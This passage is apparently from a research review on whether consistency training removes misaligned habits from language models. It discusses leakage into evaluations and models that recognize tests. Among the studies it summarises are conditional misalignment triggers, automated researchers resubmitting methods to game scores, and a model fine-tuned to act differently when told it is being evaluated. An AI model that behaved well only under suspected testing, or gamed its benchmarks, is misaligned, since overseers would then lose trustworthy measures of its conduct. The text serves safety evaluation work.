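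The developer could test the explanation directly by training copies of one organism on clean answers, with none, half or all of those answers disclosing the risk. If the explanation is right, each copy's disclosure rate on wrapped prompts should move towards the share of its clean training answers that disclose the risk.

### Faults that return with a cue

A model can also pass a test while still having the fault. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) examined three remedies for emergent misalignment. Developers can mix harmful training data with good data, train on good data afterwards, or use inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look requested. None of these is consistency training, but all three can produce reassuring test scores.

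In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3 percent of its answers were misaligned when the question specified the maritime industry. Similarly, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when it was asked about boredom on a fishing trip, compared with none for a road trip.

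Insecure code had a larger effect. After training on 90 percent insecure code and 10 percent ordinary helpful chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25.0 percent with a system prompt to format the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the training data.

Training on good data after the insecure code worked much better. With 10,000 helpful conversations, the rate was close to zero on standard questions and 0.41 percent with the Python cue. The rate with the cue was about ten times the rate without it, but still very small.

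Inoculation prompting left triggers that would be hard to guess. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. They then asked each model its name in the answer format used in training. Most of the models rarely or never said Hitler without the instruction, but with it they almost always did, compared with 31 percent for models trained without inoculation. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also triggered the persona at substantial rates, so a search limited to instructions with the same meaning as the training one would have missed this trigger.

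Africa and Mani's test of emergent misalignment may also have missed some of the fault that remained after consistency training. They planted the fault using prompts in which users said they would take significant risks for higher returns, but the 56 test questions were general. Repeating the questions with that statement attached would show whether the training removed the fault or only confined it to prompts like the ones used to plant it.

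An unfamiliar type of task can also reveal a hidden fault. Dubiński and colleagues note that in the models that had learned to cheat in Anthropic's coding environments, up to 70 percent of the misalignment remained on agentic tests after safety training. If the developer uses cheerful messages to plant a habit of reassurance, the test after training should therefore include both cheerful messages and the software agent's task.

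Consistency training can help remove such triggers, as it did in the models fine-tuned on reckless sports advice. In *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training*, Gautam and Shah applied it to models after inoculation prompting. Under the worst remaining prompt, which describes the model as malicious and evil, about 11 to 17 percent of replies were still misaligned. The original models averaged 60.1 percent under the same prompt, Gautam and Shah told a reader, so the remaining misaligned replies don't show that a fault survived. Tests with a trigger need this comparison because prompting for bad behaviour can produce it in a model with no planted fault.

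### How well planted faults represent natural ones

The main objection to model organisms is that a fault created with a small, uniform dataset may respond to training differently from one that develops naturally. Training on twenty arithmetic problems was enough to make a model sycophantic, whereas a commercial model probably becomes sycophantic through large amounts of varied feedback. Africa and Mani accept that their results may not carry over, and they did not test models that deceive strategically.

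Planted faults can be unusually easy to detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An automated investigator could work out what a model had been fine-tuned for by comparing its activations before and after the training, even on unrelated text. The paper concludes that these traces are artificially strong compared with those of realistic post-training. A method might remove such a concentrated fault easily and still fail on one spread across many behaviours.

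A model organism's response to consistency training may also depend on how its fault was planted. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites evidence that findings about the inner workings of model organisms depend strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe. A result from one recipe therefore needs checking with another.

Training sometimes fails to plant the fault. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) found only weak emergent misalignment in Qwen3-4B and used larger models instead. Africa and Mani dropped a fifth fault, a preference passed on through unrelated data, because fewer than 20 percent of 25 attempts succeeded. They also excluded individual runs where planting failed. Excluding these runs is reasonable because they have no fault to treat, but it limits the results to models that acquired the fault readily.

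The work on activation traces recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible, while keeping the fault, to make model organisms more realistic. But Dubiński and colleagues also used mixing, and it produced faults that appeared only with a cue. Before consistency training, the developer would therefore need to confirm that the planted habit of reassurance shows up in building repair and in the agent's status updates. If the habit was absent there from the start, good behaviour in those domains after training would not show whether the training had generalized.

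## How training probes leak into the evaluation

If consistency training removes a planted habit of reassurance from building repair and from the agent's status updates, the improvement could still come from leakage, meaning that information about the evaluation reached training or model selection. Software can find leakage that leaves copied text, but leakage through the developer's own decisions leaves no trace in the data.

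### Copied and reworded items

The simplest leak occurs when the same item appears in both the training and test sets. For example, two contractors, one writing training scenarios and the other writing test scenarios, might both take the same question about a sagging ceiling from a home-repair forum. The usual check looks for n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that occur in both sets, but even careful teams miss copies this way. The team behind Olmo 3 filtered the model's public training data against its benchmarks. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) still found at least 49.5 percent of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, word for word in the model's reinforcement-learning data. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

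N-gram checks miss paraphrases. For example, "Our lounge has drooped since the wall came out, which white would suit it?" shares almost no phrases with the original ceiling scenario. To find such pairs, Spiesberger and colleagues used embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1 percent of its pretraining data for items close to programming test problems, then had a language model judge the closest matches. They found at least one duplicate in content for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76 percent of problems from the competition site CodeForces. They then tested filters published by AI companies on the confirmed pairs. No filter removed more than 6.5 percent of the pairs, and together the filters removed 10.9 percent of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6 percent of the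 MBPP pairs.

Embedding search finds more overlap, but its rankings are imprecise. Only 28.4 percent of the CodeForces problems had a duplicate as their closest match, so a developer who checks only the nearest neighbour would miss most of the overlap. The judge model also missed 30.4 percent of the CodeForces pairs in which one task contained the other.

Duplicates are harder to define for tests of values than for tests of code. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. That definition makes sense for code, but the developer in the running example hopes that teaching the model to warn the patient will be enough for it to warn the homeowner. A filter that removed every scenario with the same conflict would remove the whole training set. The developer has to let the conflict recur and check that everything else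 changes, including the wording, the place where the hazard appears and the form of a good answer.

### Shared templates, generators and principles

A developer might use one language model to write every scenario, always asking for a cheerful request that mentions a serious danger in passing and changing only the subject. No scenario is repeated, but a model trained on the medical scenarios still learns how the building ones are structured.

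Training on rewritten test problems can produce large gains on the test. Spiesberger and colleagues split 250 problems from MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, into two halves and trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of one half. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66 to about 86 percent, as much as on the rewritten half. Accuracy on a separate set of detective puzzles stayed near 28 percent. They call this shallow generalization because the gain extends to new items from the same benchmark but not to a related benchmark.

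The detective puzzles are a weak comparison, since guessing would score about 24 percent and the model may have been unable to do them at all. The rewritten problems also came with reasoning by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, so imitation may explain some of the 20 points. Training on rewritten MBPP exercises also raised accuracy on a different programming test from 55 to 67 percent, so the pattern isn't universal. But the MuSR effect also appeared with a more realistic training mixture. When 500 rewritten problems replaced 5 percent of an ordinary training set, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the half without duplicates than when trained on clean data. Deleting every test item and its paraphrases from the training data would therefore not have prevented this leak.

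A training method chosen for its score on one safety benchmark can fail to improve scores on others. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built agents from Claude Opus 4.8 that propose a training method, apply it to a small model, look at the score and try again. One team of agents saw scores from a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the data a model processes. Its best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method widened the gap by 11.9 percent and closed 2.0 percent of it, respectively. Three teams that each worked on one jailbreak benchmark also improved on it, but the average change on the benchmarks they hadn't seen was within 0.03 of zero.

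Rewriting the test set can reveal a template it shares with the training probes. The developer puts the sagging ceiling into a terse inspection form, with no cheerful mood and no question about paint, and checks whether the gain remains. Rewriting may also make the hazard easier or harder to notice, so the developer needs a new baseline from the untrained model on the new version. The developer can also have people or another company's model write the test. If they are given the old instructions or a few old scenarios as examples, however, the new test will reproduce the template.

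A second generator also can't help when both sets come from one list of principles, as they did in the training experiment by Wu and colleagues. If the developer's list names fifteen kinds of hidden risk, including "a step that nobody can undo", and every scenario illustrates one of them, the model could learn fifteen warning signs without learning to rank candour above comfort. To check, the developer could collect test risks from accident reports or insurance claims, then compare the gain on risks that fit the list with the gain on risks that don't. The weak point of this check is sorting the risks, because a broad enough principle fits almost anything. For example, a broken backup may or may not count as a step that nobody can undo.

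### The same judge for reward and scoring

Suppose a language model judge assigns the reward for disclosure during training and later scores replies about building repair. If the judge gives credit for any reply that contains a heading such as "Important safety note", the trained model will learn to write the heading, and the judge will count it as success in the building repair replies too.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured a closely related bias. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained copies of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another. For a given student, let W₁ be its win rate according to the model that wrote its training data, and W₂ its win rate according to the other judge in the pair. The bias towards that student is

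(W₁ − M) / M, where M = (W₁ + W₂) / 2

and the leakage score averages this over the two students in a pair. If each judge gives its own student a win rate of 62 percent and the other judge gives that student 38 percent, M is 50 and the score is 24 percent. That is close to the actual result for GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral-7B students, which was 23.6 percent. The score fell as the judge and the writer of the training data became less closely related.

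| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In most of these experiments, the students imitated written answers. The developer's case is closer to another experiment, in which the large models only chose between two answers and the students learned from those choices. The score there was 5.2 percent. It might be higher under reinforcement learning, where a model can keep trying new replies until it finds ones the judge rates highly, but Li, Sun and colleagues didn't test that. The bias was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and larger on subjective ones, which is discouraging for tests of values.

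Adding a second judge helps only if it favours a different style from the first. For students of GPT-4o and Llama, the leakage score was close to zero (−0.1 percent for one student model and 1.7 percent for the other). This could mean that both judges were fair or that both favoured the same style, because the score measures only disagreement between them. People therefore need to grade a random sample of replies as well.

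Rewriting the replies before scoring them is less reliable. Removing their style cut the leakage score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5 to 9.0 percent in one experiment. But when Li, Sun and colleagues compared judgments with human ones, paraphrasing increased the judge's bias from 17.8 to 18.7 points. Adjusting the judge's scores using a separate set of examples lowered the bias to 7.3 points.

Asking the judge whether it recognizes its student's replies wouldn't help, because the judges did no better than guessing. But a small trained classifier identified which of three students had written a reply 82.4 percent of the time. The developer could use such a classifier to check whether a distinctive style has reached the model's replies about building repair, although finding the style wouldn't show that it affected the score.

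### Evaluation material in pretraining data

After a first trial, the developer publishes the agent task along with a paper explaining that a candid agent would report the broken backup. The next base model trains on both. That model may report the backup because it has learned the answer to a well-known test. Such text may also help a model recognize that it is being tested, a problem that needs separate controls.

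A canary string is a long random code that test designers put in every file of an evaluation. Companies can exclude documents that contain the code from pretraining, and testers can check whether a model can complete it. Both methods miss documents that lack the code, such as a news article that describes the backup test in its own words. A model can also learn from a document without memorizing a random string. Failure to complete the code is therefore weak evidence that the model never saw the test.

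Comparing the model before and after consistency training removes some of the problem, because both versions had the same pretraining. Spiesberger and colleagues relied on this comparison for two Qwen models whose pretraining data isn't public. The comparison fails if consistency training leads the model to use a memorized answer that it didn't use before. Writing new scenarios after the base model's data cutoff is safer, provided they don't follow a published template.

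*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) describes an attempt to remove pretraining exposure to the test domains by making CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, unlearn similar material before fine-tuning. Existing fine-tuning methods then lost more accuracy as the test images became more unusual. This suggests that these methods had depended on the exposure, though unlearning may also damage unrelated abilities.

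### Choosing a model on the held-out domain

If the developer saves ten checkpoints and keeps the one that discloses most often in building repair, that domain is no longer held out, even though no building scenario has entered the training data. The same is true if the developer uses building-repair results to pick a learning rate.

The classic demonstration comes from image recognition. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) trained 45,900 networks, each on several domains, and tested them on another, using nine algorithms and seven datasets. They compared three ways of choosing the training settings. The table gives accuracy on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour is a misleading clue whose relation to the label changes between domains. Invariant risk minimization looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every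 training domain, which resembles the aim of value-consistency training.

| Data for choosing the settings | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimization | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused examples from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% | −0.2 |
| Each training domain left out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 2.1 |
| Examples from the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% | 11.7 |

Nearly all of the apparent advantage depends on choosing settings with the test domain. Averaged over all seven datasets, ordinary training led by 67.0 to 66.0 percent when the researchers chose settings on the training domains, but trailed by 68.9 to 69.2 percent when they chose on the test domain. Both algorithms had 20 combinations of settings to choose from, but equal access to the test domain doesn't make the comparison fair, because a method whose results vary more with its settings gains more from that access.

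Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method is incomplete until its designers specify how to choose its settings, and that researchers should label any result that involved the test domain. Later work developed both points. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reserves one domain for model selection. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) treats the extra accuracy from choosing settings on the test domain as a measure of possible leakage, and finds that it shrinks with more test domains because the same settings rarely suit them all. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes the gains reported before 2020 largely to inconsistent evaluation.

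Papers still differ in how they select models. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) uses only the training domains, while *Moment Alignment* (2025) also reports results with test-domain selection and defends it as more realistic, because few people would deploy a model without trying it on some local data. That describes deployment well, but it doesn't help the developer in the running example, who wants to know what the model does in domains that nobody thought to check.

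One option is to leave out each training domain in turn, for example by training on medicine and finance and scoring on law. This favors settings that transfer, but each trial model learns from only two domains, and the table shows how badly the method can do on an unusual dataset. The developer can also estimate the leakage by reporting building-repair scores for both the checkpoint chosen without them and the checkpoint that scored best on them. This estimate misses unrecorded choices, such as abandoning a learning rate after glancing at the building-repair scores.

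### Redesign after seeing the results

Leakage happens most slowly through repeated redesign. For example, a model scores badly on building repair, so the developer adds scenarios about family homes to the training set and tests again. After twenty rounds of this, the model scores well. As *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out, evaluating a method on a new domain already uses that domain, and researchers look at the same benchmarks many times.

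Chance alone can produce an apparent improvement here. Suppose none of the twenty versions has any effect and each measured gain has an independent standard error of 3 points, as it would with about 270 scenarios. The best of the twenty will appear to gain 5.6 points on average. In 26 of 39 confirmed cheating attempts, the automated researchers that Chen and colleagues built resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

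Chen and colleagues expected this kind of pressure and used different evaluations for different purposes. For each of ten alignment failures, the agents could see their overall scores on three to five benchmarks, but never the test questions. The researchers kept another benchmark under a separate user account that the agents couldn't read, and used it to choose among the leading methods. They used Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents scenarios and holds a conversation with the model under test, for the final judgement. They call the hidden benchmark a validation set and Petri the test, because they didn't use Petri to select anything. They also report how each search's top method scored on the hidden benchmark before they used that benchmark for selection, and the method beat the untrained model for all ten failures.

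Their audits also suggest that the later stages of a search may add little. For deception, where Petri scores run from 1 to 10 and lower is better, a method near the bottom of the agents' ranking scored 8.1, one near the middle scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7. The winner had better benchmark scores than the middle method but did no better in the audit. Overfitting to the benchmarks would explain this, but so would a limit on how much such small models can improve. The researchers also audited only four methods for each of two failures.

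Separating the hidden benchmarks from the visible ones doesn't prevent all leakage. Chen and colleagues required each hidden benchmark to involve the same mechanism as the visible ones, and the hidden benchmark for power seeking consists of other games from the same collection. Their Petri instructions also target the behaviour that the benchmarks measure, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both conducts and scores the conversations. Their design therefore tests transfer to new scenarios under the same definition of each failure. In a later experiment on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, the agents used Petri as the target of the search. The resulting alignment score of 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model, therefore comes from the search and wasn't checked by a separate test.

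The developer can use building repair as a validation domain and seal the agent task. Someone who hasn't seen the training scenarios writes the task and keeps it from the developer, who submits one final model. A second submission would break the seal because the first result could have influenced it. Several sealed domains are better than one, since a single domain may happen to be easy. Sealing doesn't help if the task writer has independently chosen the same template as the training scenarios.

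### The distance test

The distance test uses the held-out items themselves to look for leakage that other checks missed. For each test item i, the developer computes

sᵢ = the highest cosine similarity between the item's embedding and that of any training probe

gᵢ = the disclosure rate on the item after training − the rate before

and plots g against s. If the model has learned to match probes, the gain should be large for items that resemble a probe and shrink as the resemblance fades. The developer should subtract the self-training control's gain at each distance, because a side effect of fine-tuning could raise disclosure everywhere and make the curve look flat.

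The numbers below are invented. Two models each took a test of 400 building scenarios, with 100 in each similarity band and one reply per scenario. Before training, both models disclosed the risk 40 percent of the time in every band. After training, both disclosed it 65 percent of the time overall. The self-training control did not improve.

| Similarity to the nearest training probe | Model A's gain | Model B's gain |
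|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 50 points | 27 points |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 35 points | 25 points |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12 points | 24 points |
| Below 0.6 | 3 points | 24 points |
| All scenarios | 25 points | 25 points |

Model A's gain nearly vanishes with distance. The 47-point difference between its top and bottom bands is about five times its standard error, so the cause is probably probe-matching rather than chance. The developer should still look at the distant items before drawing that conclusion, because they may be flawed or involve hazards the model doesn't know about. In a similar exercise, *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) sorted test images by how well they aligned with a model's pretraining and found that most of the labels in the lowest group were wrong.

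Model B's flat curve is weaker evidence than Model A's steep one, although Model B looks much better. Its top and bottom bands differ by 3 points, with a 95 percent interval from about −16 to 22, so the data don't rule out a substantial decline. The larger problem is that embeddings mostly capture subject matter, so they can place a scenario about a patient's two medicines far from one about a homeowner's ceiling even if both follow the same template.

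Suppose the developer sorts Model B's scenarios by form. In 300 of them, a cheerful message contains a buried hazard, and disclosure rose by 33 points. The other 100 are inspection notes and complaints, where it rose by 1 point. The average rise is still 25 points, and if each similarity band contains the same mix of forms, the curve of that rise against similarity stays flat. Model B has learned the template of a hazard buried in a cheerful message, which the embedding didn't capture.

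Embedding similarity can mislead in the other direction too. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on the non-duplicate texts closest to the MuSR problems, accuracy barely changed, going from 66 percent to 65.3 percent in one run and 68.6 percent in another. Even those texts weren't very similar to the problems, with a cosine of about 0.4, so this is only weak evidence. The developer would do better to plot the gain against several measures of distance, such as differences in wording, differences in layout as rated by people who don't know the results, and whether the same generator wrote both texts. A gain that persists as each of these distances grows is harder to attribute to probe-matching, although it could still come from a resemblance nobody measured.

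## Controls for models that recognize a test

A held-out scenario can differ from every training probe in subject, wording and layout and still look like a test. Even if an outsider writes the agent task and keeps it secret, and the developer submits only one model, the agent might find a short list of files, a single log entry that matters, and a manager who wants good news just when the backup fails. Real work is rarely this tidy, so these details can reveal the test. If the agent reports the failure because it suspects someone is checking, it may leave the same failure out of a status update when nobody is.

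Holding out a domain can't rule out that a model discloses serious risks only when it recognizes a test, because the medical, financial and legal probes also looked like tests. The rules "disclose serious risks" and "disclose serious risks when this looks like a test" fit the training data equally well, and they predict the same score in any held-out domain that looks like a test.

### What a finite set of tests can establish

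*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalizes this worry as a theorem. It treats a model as a policy that chooses replies based on the conversation so far and a signal z, anything the model can observe that correlates with being tested. The signal could be a phrase in the instructions or unnaturally neat files.

The theorem applies when the evaluator sees the model's behaviour in only a finite set of conversations, some possible models let their behaviour depend on z, and two models behave identically in every conversation the evaluator can see but differently elsewhere. For example, one model might always report the broken backup, while the other reports it only under test. The evaluator then can't distinguish the two models by the behaviour it sees. Its messages and the models' replies have the same probabilities in both cases, so each possible test record is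 as likely with one model as with the other.

The third assumption nearly states the conclusion, and Santos-Grueiro presents the result as conditional. Any finite test leaves some cases untested. The problem is worse when a model can recognize tests, because the untested cases can then include all real use, and ten thousand more scenarios of the same kind would contain the same signs of a test. But the theorem doesn't give the probability that training will produce the bad model.

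A simulation in the same paper shows how large the gap can be. Agents had to cross a grid that contained lava. Guardrails always marked the bridge in the test layouts, but only half the time in deployment. One agent avoided the lava everywhere, and another took a risky shortcut when it saw few guardrails. In 100,000 runs per agent and setting, the first agent failed 0.009 percent of the time in tests and 0.024 percent in deployment, while the second failed 0.008 percent of the time in tests and 48.4 percent in deployment.

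Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small Llama model on about 1,500 examples to show that a language model can behave this way. The model learned to output one label when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated and another when told that it was deployed, and it chose correctly every time on new user prompts. Such a switch is therefore easy to learn, but the experiment taught it directly, so the result doesn't show that ordinary safety training would produce one.

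The switch was also crude, because the model had learned to react to particular sentences rather than to recognize tests. Across 2,880 tests with reworded announcements, it gave a valid label in only 960, and 959 of those were the evaluation label, whichever setting the announcement described.

Santos-Grueiro distinguishes accidental dependence on the signal from strategic dependence. An agent with accidental dependence might have learned to look for hazards in neat folders like those it trained on, and overlook them in messy ones. This kind is close to probe-matching. An agent with strategic dependence uses the signal to pursue different aims, such as pleasing the evaluator in one setting and the manager in the other. The theorem covers both kinds because they look the same within the test. They may need different remedies, though, because more varied training scenarios should help with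 accidental dependence but could teach a strategic model to recognize more tests.

The paper also gives a limit on how far behaviour can change:

V ≤ √(2 · I(Z; R))

V is the largest difference between testing and deployment in the probability of any behaviour. R is the setting, and the mutual information I(Z; R) measures how much the model's observations Z reveal about R when both settings are equally likely. Suppose the observations amount to a single yes-or-no clue that correctly identifies either setting 60 percent of the time. The mutual information is then about 0.02 nats, so V is at most about 0.20. An agent that hides the risk in 5 percent of tests could therefore hide it in at most about 25 percent of similar real tasks. If the clue is right 95 percent of the time, the limit exceeds 0.99, so V could take almost any value.

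A developer can rarely calculate this limit, because it depends on the best possible use of every clue. Experiments only measure how well a model recognizes a test when asked, or how often it says without being asked that it suspects one.

### How researchers measure awareness

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), conducted for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), uses two measures of test awareness. Unprompted awareness is how often a model mentions, in its reasoning or reply and without being asked, that it might be in a test. Prompted awareness is how well it can distinguish tests from real use when asked. Neither measure shows whether suspecting a test changes the model's behavior.

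The researchers also separated clues in the task, such as a request to help make another AI system less protective of itself, from clues in the environment, such as a tool that returns implausible output. To isolate the environmental clues, they collected records of their institute's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A language model summarized each task, and the researchers reran the tasks in a simulator built on the auditing tool Petri.

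The models then saw one real transcript and one simulated transcript and had to pick which was the test. Most did worse than chance, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62 percent of the time. But the models still recognized scenarios about sabotaging safety research, which ran in the same simulator. Souly and colleagues read the models' explanations and found that they often mentioned the high stakes. Most of the remaining clues therefore seem to come from the task.

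A model that scores below chance because it consistently picks the wrong transcript can tell real transcripts from simulated ones but has reversed the labels. All the real transcripts came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each model produced its own simulated ones, so differences in writing style may have affected the comparison.

Souly and colleagues point out that suspicion caused by the task need not spoil a test if the same tasks are equally common in real use, because the model would be suspicious there too. This may apply to the broken backup, since backups do fail, but it is less likely to apply to research sabotage.

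Rates of unprompted awareness vary widely, even for one model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports a rate of about 13 percent in tests by the company's automated auditor. In the same document, UK AISI reports 16.6 percent in scenarios where the model might be replaced, and Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports 58 percent in its own evaluations. In the research-sabotage scenarios, Souly and colleagues found 26.5 percent without reasoning and 36.3 percent with it. The developer in the running example therefore can't take an awareness rate from someone else's tests.

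The simulator, a language model that plays the user and operates the tools, can also hide some awareness, because it may rewind the conversation when the tested model becomes suspicious. Souly and colleagues therefore report results both for the last version of each conversation and for all versions. Counting only the last would favour conversations in which the model didn't voice suspicion, though it might still have been suspicious. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning, so it may have recognized one.

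Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for awareness of being tested inside six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of prompts from earlier research that differed only in whether the model seemed to be talking to a real user or an evaluator. They averaged the differences in activations to get a direction for this awareness, then scored new prompts by their position along it.

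In each model's best layer, this score distinguished honesty-benchmark prompts from real ChatGPT conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. A randomly chosen benchmark prompt scored as more test-like than a randomly chosen conversation more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The two sets also differed in topic, style and length, so the score may partly reflect those differences, although the closely matched training pairs make this less likely.

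The same models rarely mentioned tests, and a judge gave at least 93.9 percent of each model's replies the lowest score for stated awareness. The internal score barely predicted which prompts led a model to mention a test, with a rank correlation below 0.19 in every model. Mentions were so rare that even a perfect relationship couldn't have produced a correlation near 1. Still, a model's failure to mention a test is poor evidence that it takes the scenario for real use.

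Heidari and colleagues also compared four training stages of the Olmo 3 models. The internal distinction was already present in the base models, became clearer after supervised fine-tuning, and changed little after that. The table gives the percentage of replies with any sign of stated awareness.

| Stage | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
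| After preference training | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Reasoning version | 3.2% | 6.1% |

Awareness increased steadily only in the larger model. Base models may be less inclined to comment on a prompt, so their low rates don't show that they recognized fewer tests. The developer should measure awareness immediately before and after consistency training, and in the self-training control, because earlier stages of training may already have increased it.

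### Training on scenarios that resemble tests

Claude Sonnet 4.5's training shows why value-consistency training might make a model more aware of being tested. Anthropic found that the model mentioned tests more often as training went on, and that internal features associated with fake or suspicious content became more active on prompts that tempted it to misbehave. Some of those prompts closely resembled training scenarios.

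Anthropic can't fully explain the increase, but expects that it is related to broader harmlessness training, which covered behaviours similar to those in some of the tests. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment supports it. A proper check would compare the model with a copy trained without the added scenarios.

It is also unclear what the training changed. When UK AISI asked an early version of the model to classify scenarios as tests or real use, the model did about as well as previous models, although it mentioned tests far more often. Anthropic suggests that the model could already recognize tests near the start of post-training, and that this recognition then became more prominent. The medical, financial and legal probes could also make it more prominent, because they reward the model for its choices in contrived dilemmas.

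Some evidence links awareness of being tested to better behaviour. In Apollo Research's tests, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no strategic deception, while other models showed rates of up to 12 percent. In at least some cases, it was more likely to be honest when its reasoning showed high awareness, so Apollo couldn't rule out that awareness partly explained this result.

Anthropic observed that models rarely act harmfully when they say they are being evaluated. It cites a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues for the same pattern. That study examined training against scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that the developers didn't intend. The pattern doesn't prove that recognizing a test makes models behave well, because a crude scenario may be both easy to recognize and easy to refuse.

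Test awareness can also rise without much effect on behaviour. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. The developer therefore needs to measure how test awareness affects disclosure, as well as how often it occurs.

### Making the test more like real use

The simplest control is to remove the signs of a test. Anthropic filtered out some implausible messages from its automated auditor, and awareness scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were about 25 percent higher without the filter. Souly and colleagues improved the simulator, and 74 percent of the time Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged their transcripts less test-like than those from the original Petri.

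In the running example, the developer could collect real migration jobs, remove private details and add a broken backup to some of them. The agent would then encounter unfinished notes, irrelevant files and ordinary requests. Someone who hasn't seen the training probes could choose where the failure appears.

A replayed job stops matching the original once the agent departs from the record. If the agent opens a file that the original worker never opened, the simulator has to invent its contents. A task that almost never occurs in practice will also look like a test, even in realistic surroundings. And if the developer keeps rewriting scenarios until the model stops mentioning tests, the final set may include scenarios that the model still recognizes as tests but doesn't mention.

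### Comparing the same task in two settings

The developer can vary the clues that suggest a test and measure the effect, instead of trying to remove every clue. Each agent task gets a test-like version, with a bare folder and instructions that mention an assessment, and a deployment-like version based on a real job. Both versions contain the same broken backup, and a status update that omits it counts as a violation. The numbers below are invented.

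| Setting | Violations before training | Violations after training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-like | 30% | 5% | 25 points |
| Deployment-like | 32% | 20% | 12 points |

The reduction was 25 points in the test-like setting and 12 in the deployment-like one, so 13 points of the test-like improvement depend on the setting. Using only test-like tasks would have made consistency training seem about twice as effective as it was in the deployment-like setting. Training also widened the gap between the two settings from 2 points to 15.

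If each percentage came from 200 independent runs, the 95 percent interval for the 13-point difference would be about 2 to 24 points. That would be evidence that the setting mattered, but the size of the effect would still be very uncertain.

The remaining 12 points are an estimate of the improvement in real use. They may overstate it, because the model might suspect that some of the deployment-like tasks are tests. If self-training alone reduced violations in those tasks from 32 to 26 percent, the consistency objective would account for only 6 of the 12 points.

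The weakness of this design is that the two versions may differ in other ways. A real job contains more files, so the agent may miss the log entry among them. The developer can ask the model whether each set of files contains a danger, or add equally distracting files to the test-like version. A third version that keeps the real files but explicitly mentions an assessment would help isolate the effect of that mention. None of these comparisons shows whether the dependence is accidental or strategic.

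### Changing the model's internal signal

Researchers can also leave the scenario unchanged and suppress the model's internal representation of being tested. Anthropic did this by pushing Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations away from directions linked with fakery, fiction and machine-generated text. This sometimes made the model behave worse, most often by complying with harmful instructions or going along with leading scenarios.

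Even in the worst case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was no more misaligned in these tests than Claude Opus 4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that awareness accounts for some but not all of the improvement over those models. The main advantage of this method over reading a model's reasoning is that it can reveal the influence of awareness the model never mentions.

It is hard to know what else the intervention changed. A representation of "fake or suspicious content" might also help a model notice fraud, so suppressing it could make the model more gullible in real use as well as less aware of tests. The increase in harmful compliance may therefore overstate the influence of test recognition.

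Interventions can also damage a model's answers. When Heidari and colleagues pushed activations towards the "being tested" direction, average stated awareness rose by as much as 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale, but some of the stronger interventions made Qwen3-32B return empty replies. The experiment measured only what models wrote about tests, so it doesn't show whether they behaved better.

For the agent task, the developer could apply the same intervention before and after consistency training and count violations each time. Pushing activations in random directions by the same amount would show how many violations come from disrupting the model in general. The developer should also check that the agent can still find and describe the broken backup.

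### Monitoring real use

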